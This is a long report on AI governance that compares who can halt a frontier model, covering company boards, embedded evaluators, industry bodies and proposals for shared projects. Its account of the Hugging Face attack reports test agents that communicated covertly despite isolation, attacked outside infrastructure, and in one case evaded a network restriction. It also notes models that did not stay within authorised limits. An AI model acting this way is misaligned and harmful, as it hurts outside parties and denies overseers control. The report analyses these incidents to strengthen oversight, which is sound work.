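Either a single decider or a shared decision can be slower. Say each of five partners has a one in five chance of taking longer than a week to reach a verdict. A project that needs all five verdicts will overrun the week 67 per cent of the time, and one with a single decider 20 per cent. A majority vote needs only three verdicts and overruns about 6 per cent of the time. These figures hold only if the partners work in parallel and need no meeting. If they have to negotiate first, one decider could easily be faster. Five reviews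 also take about five times as much staff time as one.

Stopping a test that has gone wrong is a different problem, because waiting even for a third vote could be dangerous. The partners could let any one of them order a short hold and require a majority to extend it. A mistaken hold would then delay the test by a few hours or days, a much smaller loss than permanently blocking a safe model, as in the example.

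### When checkers rely on one another

The example assumes that error rates stay the same however many partners there are. The political scientist Scott Sagan questioned this kind of assumption in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), which argued that adding guards to a nuclear site could make it less secure. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes his three reasons at length. An extra component can cause a failure that disables all the others, as when one aircraft engine catches fire and destroys the rest. People may do less because they expect somebody else to do the work, which Sagan calls social shirking. And people who feel protected by a backup may take bigger risks.

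Sagan explained the Challenger accident partly by the last of these. The cold had weakened both rubber seals in the joint that failed, but managers who had been inclined to postpone the launch changed their minds when somebody reminded them of the second seal.

Shirking matters most for the five partners. If each checks less carefully because four others are also checking, and passes a dangerous model with probability 0.25 instead of 0.10, the majority releases 10.4 per cent of dangerous models. One careful partner working alone would release 10 per cent.

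How much people shirk is uncertain. Sagan illustrated the effect with a model in which one guard is 75 per cent effective and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everybody's effectiveness, so a force of six is useless. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that no public data support those numbers. If each new guard instead reduces the others' effectiveness by 15 per cent of its current level, the force never becomes useless, and with a 5 per cent reduction it soon approaches full effectiveness. Bunn added that larger numbers can make people more reliable, for example by allowing a rule that nobody does a critical job alone.

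There is some experimental evidence for shirking. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, people who shared the job of watching an automated system, and didn't expect feedback on their own performance, found 25 per cent fewer failures than people working alone. Even their combined results were no better than those of one person. When they expected individual feedback, they worked about as carefully as people working alone, and the team did better than a single person.

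Partners in an AI project could apply this by each recording their verdict, and the tests behind it, before seeing the others' verdicts. Someone could also occasionally add a model with a known fault to the review without warning, then tell each partner whether they had found the fault. This would discourage shirking and give the project its own estimates of how often each partner is wrong and how often partners are wrong at the same time.

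## Who can stop an AI company's model

For most of the leading AI models of 2026, nobody outside the company that made them has a vote, whereas the five partners in the last example each had a vote on every model. Outside testers, investors and governments may have some influence, but the right to stop a training run, test or release nearly always belongs to an executive, committee or board connected to the developer.

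### OpenAI's two-part board

OpenAI's rules are unusually detailed because the attorneys general of California and Delaware insisted on some of them. In October 2025 the company became a public benefit corporation, a business whose directors may weigh a public purpose against profit. The non-profit that had controlled it, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept a large stake. The attorneys general obtained 20 concessions before allowing the change. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group critical of the change, has reviewed how well OpenAI is keeping to them.

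The corporation's directors may consider only the company's mission, not its shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security issues. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees how the corporation develops and releases models, and can order measures to reduce a risk, including halting a release. The Foundation alone appoints the corporation's directors, and it can remove them.

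OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff, judges whether a model has crossed a risk threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that the group's leaders rotate every year, which OpenAI said would balance continuity with fresh views. The director of Naval Reactors serves for at least eight years. A leader who will return to an ordinary job the next year may find it harder to delay a colleague's product.

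The Foundation's committee has used its power. Zico Kolter, who chairs it, testified at the Musk trial that it had twice formally requested a delay, and that its questions had held up other models. He said nobody had pushed back. This is some of the best evidence that an AI company will obey a hold from its own overseers, but the public doesn't know which models he meant, how long the delays lasted or what the company lost because of them.

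The committee's independence is more doubtful. In September 2026 Kolter was the only member of the Foundation's board who didn't also sit on the corporation's board. The concessions required a second such director within a year of the restructuring, but with about a month left OpenAI had not named one. Two newly appointed directors run companies that buy from OpenAI. The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have their own staff. OpenAI also hasn't published its definition of "safety and security", so outsiders can't tell whether the committee could stop an internal test or only a release.

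### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as it stood in 2025, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided together whether the safeguards allowed the company to release a model. They had to tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust of their decision before going ahead, but did not need approval from either. The officer was one of the company's founders. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, so the division of duties may have changed.

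The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust are outsiders with no financial stake in the company. They choose their own successors and can elect a majority of the directors. They can't halt a release themselves, but they can replace the directors who allowed it. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without its consent.

Under Google DeepMind's safety framework of early 2025, internal councils reviewed plans for dealing with risky models. Meta's framework of the same period left the decision to its senior leaders. In both cases, the people reviewing a model worked for the company releasing it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, controls most of its shareholder votes, and Google's two founders together control most of the votes at its parent company. Zuckerberg can therefore replace anyone at Meta to whom an employee could appeal a decision about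 safety.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, partly for its governance. But OpenAI's structure for stopping a release looks stronger on paper than Anthropic's, because a committee of a separate legal entity can halt the release directly.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI had the authority to make every decision in the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face. It owned the models and the computers, wrote the rules for the evaluation and employed the people monitoring it. It could stop the tests without any partner's agreement. Not For Private Gain compiled much of the following sequence of events from disclosures by OpenAI and its researchers.

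- **May 2026:** Agents that were supposed to be working in isolation start leaving one another messages on an internal service. An OpenAI team notices but doesn't understand the significance.
- **27 June:** Staff responding to suspicious activity trace it to the evaluation. They advise that stopping it "was not required".
- **4 July:** The agents' activity crashes an internal server. OpenAI rebuilds it, which also happens to erase the messages.
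- **7 July:** OpenAI resumes its cyber evaluations. The agents soon find another way to communicate.
- **11–13 July:** About 700 of some 1,200 agents take part in an attack on Hugging Face.
- **21 July:** OpenAI announces that its models were responsible. It had worked this out only after Hugging Face made the attack public.

The team that saw the messages in May, the responders in June and whoever approved the restart in July therefore each had a chance to prevent the attack. It isn't public who made the final decision each time, or whether anyone told the Safety and Security Committee. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the committee may have had formal authority to stop the tests, but the responders seem to have had real authority in June, because they had the information and their advice appears to have settled the matter.

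OpenAI normally monitors its models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it also didn't run those monitors on these evaluations. In its 37-page report, OpenAI concedes that it should have responded more quickly to some early signals, according to IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026). OpenAI thinks its usual protections would probably have flagged the behaviour in time. Tom's Guide reports that OpenAI also found its agents were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the set-up it uses for the public version of ChatGPT.

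Requiring written permission to run an evaluation without monitoring might have helped, because somebody would have had to explain why the most dangerous tests should have less supervision than a public chatbot. Jake Williams, a security specialist quoted by IANS, argues that OpenAI's security team knew the agents were exploiting the internal service and was negligent in not adding monitoring. He was speaking in hindsight, but the staff who restarted the tests on 7 July had just dealt with a crash that the agents had caused.

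The main outside account, by METR and the research group Redwood Research, also depended on OpenAI's cooperation. Their planned two-day visit grew to six days over three trips. They received a fuller set of transcripts only on the last trip, after pointing out gaps, according to Reuters. They left much of the reading to AI agents because there was so much material. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, later said the agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The sequence of events described here may therefore need some correction as more information comes out.

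The incident is strong evidence that giving one body the right to make every decision is not enough to keep a project disciplined. It supports a more modest version of premise 2, in which the body also needs staff who recognise a warning, a rule that they report it to their superiors, and a default of stopping while someone investigates.

### Pauses that OpenAI imposed on itself

OpenAI has stopped its own work several times since, at some disadvantage to itself. On 20 July, the day before it disclosed the attack, OpenAI described a separate case in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). Staff had been trying out a model trained to work for long periods on a single task. It failed in ways that the tests before internal release had missed, so OpenAI suspended access and turned the failures into new tests.

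In August OpenAI paused some training and testing as its next model, GPT-6 Astra, approached the "critical" level of cyber capability in the company's safety framework. On 18 August it announced new safeguards and slower training, and ten days later it restarted its largest training run. The framework requires OpenAI to stop development when a model reaches the critical level. It was also supposed to specify safeguards for such a model before one existed, but OpenAI hadn't updated it since April 2025. Not For Private Gain objects that the company was therefore improvising.

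OpenAI paused work before it had written the conditions for restarting. This is a weakness because the managers who wanted to restart could then have a say in what counted as safe enough. The law is little help, because OpenAI promises to stop development at the critical level only in its voluntary framework. A narrower document it published in May to comply with Californian and European rules omits that promise, and California can penalise the company only for breaking the narrower document.

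A larger pause followed in September. The Press Trust of India, citing OpenAI, reported that on the 20th an agent in a training run got past a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI ended that run and then said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models where software tools were involved. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume the work once it was confident in its additional safeguards.

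Days later the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In OpenAI's own tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. None of these reports establishes whether the executives, the advisory group or the Foundation's committee made the decision.

These stops count against the strong form of premise 3, because insiders with a schedule to keep gave up time and probably money. But they came during an unusual few months: OpenAI had just lost control of its agents in public, and California's attorney general announced an investigation of the company in September. A company in that position might stop work to protect its reputation, and the same managers could be less willing to stop in a quieter year. OpenAI also didn't need approval from anyone outside the company to start again.

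### What the evaluators can see

Anthropic and OpenAI have offered their embedded evaluators rather different terms.

Anthropic has given six METR researchers work laptops, office space and tools roughly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. METR is the only evaluator so far in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but, like METR, can publish without Anthropic's approval. Organisations in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety non-profit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish the results.

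OpenAI's four agreements are closer to separate research projects. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a project on whether models try to undermine the controls on them. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far (training by trial and reward). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems.

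| Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with tools close to those of Anthropic's risk teams | METR decides. Anthropic can request removals in narrow categories, such as customer data |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Narrow reviews | Anthropic must give permission |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models and training records | Two reports, from which OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information |
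| METR at OpenAI | One large training run, within agreed limits | OpenAI's usual practice is to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose major redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, with a handful of models and selected tests | Transluce decides, subject to redactions, but can publish nothing on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models during training | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

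The restriction on Transluce matters because a model that only employees use can still do damage, as the Hugging Face attack showed. Transluce will see at least one such model and can't tell the public what it finds. But it will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, and can take disputes over access or redactions there.

Employees who aren't on an approved list can contact Apollo's team, but the team must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's report on the agreements. Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo could check that week's logs, provided it had access to them. Otherwise it might have to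 write that it had learned something relevant that OpenAI declined to confirm, which readers would find hard to interpret.

thezvi points out that none of the four projects examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. That would be the most direct check on discipline. An evaluator could ask for a list of the waivers granted in the past six months, or how long each ordered stop took, without learning anything about how to build a model. METR's assignment is also narrower than its own proposal for such assessments, as OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote. OpenAI describes all this as a first phase, and it and Transluce intend to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027.

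### Money and bargaining power

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only the computing, equipment and workspace. METR doesn't accept payment from AI companies either. But it has disclosed that free computing and access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with these companies, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

Accenture, a consulting firm, has closer commercial ties to Anthropic. In September, Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work, and Anthropic pays Accenture directly. The two companies also run a joint business group that sells Anthropic's products to other firms, so a harsh report could hurt Accenture's sales. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argues that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies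 they assess.

Even a well-funded evaluator is in a weak position if the developer can choose another one. Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, mainly because they feared leaking trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew controlled their own conclusions, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve whole texts.

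SecureBio agreed to five working days for testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release and got four. A standard that several evaluators have adopted suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio couldn't make OpenAI delay the release. It reduced the scope of its work and disclosed that it had done so.

The published terms don't let any of these evaluators order a hold. At Anthropic, METR can publish an objection, which is the third of the six grades of decision right. Transluce can bring its concerns to a committee that can stop a release, which may be more useful than publicity if the committee has the time and staff to read the findings.

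### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Evaluators with limited access depend heavily on employees willing to explain what the evaluators are looking at. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR.

Korbak said OpenAI told him, without giving details or putting anything in writing, that he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR. He pointed out that talking to METR was his job, and he believes he was really dismissed for repeatedly warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. The Indian Express'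 *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that the three told the Safety and Security Committee in a letter that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

OpenAI denies punishing anyone for raising safety concerns. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, it said an internal investigation had confirmed that the three researchers mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. It added that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. In a statement on X, summarised in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI said it agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' letter and was still committed to bringing in outside evaluators.

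OpenAI hasn't described the alleged breach, and none of the evidence is public, so nobody outside the company can judge who is right. A company has to be able to dismiss people who leak its secrets. But employees who don't know what the three did wrong don't know how to avoid it, so their safest course is to tell evaluators as little as possible. OpenAI could reduce this effect without revealing any secrets by publishing what its staff may discuss with evaluators.

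### A voluntary accord and a legal power

The White House accord of September 2026 doesn't give anyone the power to stop a company's model either. The executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed a one-page document listing four safety measures, including a review by an independent auditor or evaluator. President Trump called it "morally binding". The document doesn't specify how the reviews should work, so a company can count a fairly limited one. According to ITPro, OpenAI has said that its four agreements support its commitments under the accord.

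The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission compulsory powers over developers of general-purpose models. The Commission can demand documents from a developer, and can test its model or appoint independent experts to do so. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU, or withdraw the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect in August 2026.

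The Commission's powers under the Act come closer to a binding right to decide than anything else outside the companies, but they apply late in a model's life. The Act excludes models that a company uses only for research and development before putting them on the market, so the Commission could hardly have stopped OpenAI's tests in June 2026, at least for the unreleased model. The Commission also has to learn of a problem before it can act, and the Act encourages but does not require developers to bring in outside evaluators.

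An American court may force OpenAI to change how it develops and tests models, which the accord doesn't do. In November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and the corporation under the state's consumer protection and public nuisance laws, asking a judge to order such changes (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026)). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has found, as CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports. No court has ruled on the case. If Bonta wins, the order would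 bind OpenAI even if its committee disagreed, but it would probably come long after the tests in question.

### Should an evaluator be able to order a stop?

There is a reasonable argument for giving evaluators no decision rights. If METR could approve or refuse a release, it would share responsibility for the result. If the model later caused harm, METR would be investigating its own decision, much like the NASA official who had to review safety work he had advised on. An evaluator that only reports has no past approval to defend. It may also see more, since a developer has less reason to hide unfinished results from an evaluator that can't stop the project over them. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives outside assessors this sort of role, confirming or adding to the evidence for the company's safety claims.

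An evaluator with no power to stop a model isn't necessarily free to be frank. Depending on the developer's goodwill can bias a report, just as responsibility for an earlier decision can. METR and Redwood stood by their findings on the Hugging Face attack and said that, apart from redactions, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they also acknowledged that they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting evaluators in, and that this had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. An organisation with a legal right of entry wouldn't have needed to worry about this.

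The argument is also stronger against a power to approve than against a power to pause. An evaluator that orders a three-day hold because the logs are incomplete hasn't endorsed anything. Somebody else would then have to decide whether to extend or lift the hold, and at OpenAI the obvious candidate is the Safety and Security Committee. The evaluator could still criticise the committee's decision afterwards. The drawbacks would be some mistaken delays and perhaps less candour from the developer's staff.

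Such a hold would have to cover more than releases. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. An evaluator who could only delay the launch couldn't have stopped the evaluation on 27 June, when OpenAI's responders decided that it could continue.

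## AI consortia, testing networks and proposals for a shared project

An evaluator with the power to pause OpenAI's tests would have no authority over Anthropic's or Google's. Rival developers would need a shared body with that power over all of them. Developers already share several bodies, and so do governments, but none of these can order a member to stop work. Some people therefore want governments to create one that could, and a few want it to have sole control of the world's most advanced AI.

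### Two industry bodies

The Frontier Model Forum is an association of the largest AI developers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, an executive director runs it under an operating board of representatives from the member companies. The members would therefore be choosing their own rules if the Forum made any.

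To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company has to show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale and publicly acknowledge that such models pose risks, according to the Forum's *Membership*. The Forum advises its members more than it directs them. Its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) leaves developers to choose their own mix of outside checks. The right mix depends on how close a model is to a capability threshold, where the developer will deploy it, what expertise the company has in-house and which risks are of concern. Because the developer makes all these judgements, it could commission very little outside testing and still follow the guidance. A member that ignored the guidance might face some embarrassment, but it could still release its model.

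The Forum could help more with fault reporting than with the other three signs of discipline. In March 2025 it announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The four developers whose models attacked outsiders from Irregular's test environments all belonged to the Forum, yet the public learned of their incidents separately over seven weeks. The developers may have warned one another privately, but none of them has said so. Irregular, the company that could see the whole pattern, probably wouldn't qualify for membership because it builds tests rather than frontier models.

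MLCommons is a much more open consortium, best known for MLPerf, a set of benchmarks that measure how fast computers train and run AI models. Companies, universities, governments and individuals can take part. According to MLCommons' *Join Our Community*, representatives of voting members can chair working groups and stand in elections. In *Congratulations and Welcome to our new WG Chairs and BoD members*, Kanter (2024) announced the results of one such election, for terms running to 2026. When MLCommons introduced its policy for working groups, it told them they had to follow common bylaws and keep minutes in a set format.

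MLCommons also controls the right to publish a result under the MLPerf name, which its members want. Competitors review one another's submissions before publication, so verification works fairly well. A separate "open" division works somewhat like a waiver. Companies can depart from the reference model there, and readers know that the results aren't directly comparable with the others. But a company that dislikes the rules can decline to submit and still sell its chip, because MLCommons controls only what its members publish under the MLPerf name, not what they build.

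### How the government institutes agree

The government institutes' network has only ten members, and each answers to its own government. The United States was its first chair. At the network's launch in 2024, the U.S. Department of Commerce said it hoped to avoid a patchwork of rules that could hamper innovation. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, urged the members to seek consensus on some safety practices, particularly the safety frameworks in which companies set out how they will handle dangerous models.

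The network's published agreements have so far dealt with measurement. Its first best-practice document, NAAIMES (2026), explains how outside evaluators can choose an evaluation, match the settings and scoring so that results are comparable, draw out a model's full ability and keep adequate logs. Evaluators that follow it should produce better tests, but it doesn't determine what a developer must do if a model fails.

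When members disagree, they leave the question open. After their meeting in San Diego, for example, UK AISI reported that attendees had not reached consensus on how flexible report templates should be. They also left open how much evaluators should disclose about tests of dangerous capabilities. Individual institutes then published their own answers. According to UK AISI, Canada's institute argued that evaluators should be open about a test's purpose and method but could withhold hazardous data or details of how to get round a model's safeguards.

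This is an easy way to keep ten governments talking, because no member has to accept a decision it dislikes, but it would not work for a question that needs a single answer within days. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that the American institute will keep advocating for American interests in the network. A government that takes this approach to benchmark settings will probably be at least as protective of its power to decide on releases.

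### What the joint tests made comparable

The network ran its first two joint tests in November 2024 and February 2025. Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second test, which examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Its members published the third test, on AI agents, in July 2025.

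In the third test, Singapore ran the main tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information itself, then sent the transcripts to the other institutes with instructions for judging them. The institutes used 156 tasks in each of nine languages. On average, a larger model behaved safely on about 46 per cent of tasks and a smaller one on about 23 per cent. Differences between languages were harder to interpret because each model attempted the set only once in each language, and two percentage points amounted to about three tasks.

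The same score could also mean different things in different languages. On tasks involving sensitive information, the smaller model scored 8 points better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team thinks this was because it was less able to carry out malicious instructions in Farsi, not because it was safer, as a better score would normally suggest. If so, the model will become less safe in Farsi as its Farsi improves. The common scoring rule made the results look comparable, and it took people who knew Farsi to see why they weren't.

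People also disagreed about what counted as safe, for example whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. The verdicts of the institutes' AI judges differed from those of the human annotators on about 23 and 28 per cent of tasks on average. France thought that the judges' instructions required them to work out something the testers already knew, so it wrote a simpler version and tried it on another model. The report describes this as a variation and leaves it out of the main safety results. An institute could therefore use its own method without affecting the others, which is harder when the disagreement is about whether to release a model.

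For the cybersecurity tests, the institutes started from a stricter baseline. They fixed the temperature, the tools and the amount of text the two models could process, then varied one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark affected success most. Changing the prompt or removing one tool made no significant difference, and doubling the text limit produced almost no extra successes. Uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. These results help a network decide which settings its members have to agree on, although they come from only two openly released models.

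The two models ran at the same nominal temperature, but two other settings that affect randomness differed between them. One model could choose from every possible next word, while the other could choose only from the more likely ones. The institutes think this may explain why raising the temperature hurt only the first model, whose average score on one benchmark fell by about 39 per cent between temperatures of 0.55 and 1.15.

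The report's summary reverses this result. The detailed analysis by UK AISI and its partners finds, with several charts as evidence, that Model E got worse at high temperatures and Model F did not. The list of key findings wrongly reports that Model F got worse, and UK AISI's web summary repeats the mistake. The mistake did no harm, but nine governments or their institutes had contributed to the exercise and divided the analysis among themselves, so each could reasonably have expected another to compare the summary with the results.

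The institutes also found some faults in the test environments only after running the tests, by reading transcripts. The instructions for one task gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. On another task, the test machine couldn't download a file that opened normally in a web browser.

On the four signs, the network does best at reporting faults, since the institutes published these errors with the results. They also recorded each departure from the baseline, much as a project would record a waiver. Verification was weaker because it came after the runs. The exercise offers no evidence about holds. The agents in the fraud tests used simulated tools and couldn't affect the real world, so nobody needed to stop them.

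### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reported Anthropic's results, and OpenAI (2025) published its own on the same day in August. The companies are close competitors, so the exercise is one of the better tests of what rivals will do for each other without a common authority.

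Each company chose its own tests and wrote its own report. Each tested the other's models through the public developer interface, and relaxed some of the outer safety filters on its own models so that they wouldn't interfere. Anthropic had no access to the private reasoning of OpenAI's models, so it left out tests that depended on it. The companies exchanged results before publishing them, to reduce the chance of serious misunderstandings.

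In Anthropic's simulations, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often cooperated with clearly harmful requests, including requests for help with planning attacks. OpenAI's o3 matched or outperformed Anthropic's own models on most of the tests. OpenAI found that the Claude models resisted attempts to extract hidden instructions but refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in a test of how often models make up facts. It was also easier to get the Claude models to go against their safety training than o3 and o4-mini.

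The test set-ups caused some of the difference between models. Anthropic had built its test software for Claude, so OpenAI's models had to call tools in an unfamiliar way. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in about 6 per cent of transcripts, almost certainly for this reason. Bowman and colleagues disclosed the problem and didn't attempt precise comparisons. Some of OpenAI's prompts were originally developed against its own models, so Claude may have scored well only because they targeted another model's weaknesses. A shared technical authority could have required a common set-up, but this might have reduced the variety that made the exercise useful, because each company was looking for things the other hadn't thought to test.

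Neither company could require the other to fix anything or to hand over an unreleased model. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August, before the results came out, and Anthropic had not tested it. The models that were tested were already on sale, so the exercise couldn't delay a release. Both companies later reported progress on some of the problems. OpenAI said that GPT-5 was much less prone to flattering users and agreeing with them, and Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.1 was better at resisting misuse. The companies might have made these improvements anyway, since OpenAI noted that Anthropic's findings generally matched its existing research priorities.

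Either company could also have ended the exercise by cutting off access. Shortly afterwards, Anthropic revoked a different OpenAI team's access, alleging that OpenAI had broken Anthropic's terms of service, according to *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said the two events were unrelated. Even so, a tester that needs a competitor's permission can't count on having it next year.

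The companies therefore reported their findings well and explained the shortcomings of their tests reasonably well. Waivers hardly arose because there were few common requirements to waive. Nobody had the right to order a hold. Bowman and colleagues expected such closely coordinated work to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing because it takes so much organising. They thought publishing the tests would often be more practical, since anyone could then run them without negotiating with a competitor.

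### Can an industry body acquire binding powers?

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body, funded by industry and overseen by the American government, that would test models before release. Its reviews would be voluntary at first but could become binding rules on access to the most powerful systems, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Two weeks later Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for mandatory safety testing.

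The Standards Authority for Frontier AI that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been planning since September resembles Hassabis's proposal, but reportedly without the government oversight, which could be a serious weakness. Its model is FINRA, which can fine American brokers or expel them. FINRA can do this because federal law requires nearly all brokers who deal with the public to belong to it, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises its work and reviews its rules. An expelled broker has to stop selling to the public, but an AI developer expelled from a voluntary authority could still release new models.

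The three companies could give their authority some power by contract, for example by promising to pay a large penalty if they release a model that failed the authority's tests. They could also persuade cloud companies and large customers to refuse models without its approval. No public report suggests they have agreed to do either. As of late November 2026, no AI company is known to have given an industry or international body the right to stop its work.

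### Proposals for a project with binding authority

Some proposals would replace competing developers with a shared project, or at least put a large shared project beside them.

The most sweeping proposal is the Multinational AGI (artificial general intelligence) Consortium, or MAGIC, which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would ban all other advanced AI development and share the benefits of MAGIC's work, while companies could go on building narrower systems. MAGIC would focus on safety and work in highly secure facilities. Their proposal does not address whether the ban is politically feasible or set out detailed rules for enforcing it.

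People who call for a "CERN for AI" usually mean something less drastic. In 2017 the psychologist Gary Marcus suggested an international AI research effort modelled on CERN. In January 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, published a blueprint for a laboratory with a European core and room for partners outside the EU. The think tank estimated the cost at roughly €30 billion to €35 billion over the first three years. A month later Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, compared the EU's planned AI "gigafactories" to CERN. These are large computing centres on several sites, and sharing them wouldn't by itself give anyone authority over what their users build.

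Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation, prefer a commercial model. Their *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that AGI would have mainly commercial uses, so a body that sold a service is a better guide than a physics laboratory or a weapons programme. Intelsat was an international organisation that built and ran communications satellites. Eleven countries, led by the United States, founded it in 1964.

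MAGIC is an outline, and a treaty would have to supply much of the detail. CERN and Intelsat have actual rules, and the table shows what an AI project would take on if it copied them.

| | MAGIC, as proposed | CERN | Intelsat, from 1973 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | States that sign up to the ban | Mostly European states | Any state in the International Telecommunication Union |
| Votes | For the treaty to settle | One per state | On the board, in proportion to investment, with a cap of 40 per cent for any one governor |
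| Control of equipment | The consortium would hold the advanced models and the computers that train them | CERN owns the collider, and outside institutes supply most of the detectors | Intelsat owned the satellites, and members' telecoms companies ran the ground stations |
| Power to stop work | Member states would stop all rival development | CERN controls the site and the beams | The board decided which ground stations could connect |
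| Leaving | For the treaty to settle | Written notice, taking effect at the end of a financial year | Written notice |

Intelsat's control over ground stations is the most useful feature for a safety authority to copy. A country could build its own station but needed approval to connect it to the satellites. The board set the technical criteria and could monitor the station's performance. An AI project might keep the model weights on its own computers and let a member's laboratory connect only after an inspection. The project would then control something its members couldn't proceed without. OpenAI had no such control when Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India.

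Intelsat's voting rule also prevented any one country from vetoing a decision. A substantive decision needed the support of either four governors who together held two-thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, regardless of their voting share. If the United States held its full 40 per cent, it could block a proposal under the first test, but nearly all the other governors acting together could pass it under the second.

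The effect of a two-thirds rule on an AI project would depend largely on which decisions it covered. A minority with slightly more than a third of the votes could usually block the release of a dangerous model if release required two-thirds, but it could usually keep a dangerous test running if ordering a hold required two-thirds. A charter would therefore need to make it easier to stop a test or hold back a model than to start or release one.

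### How well the historical models fit

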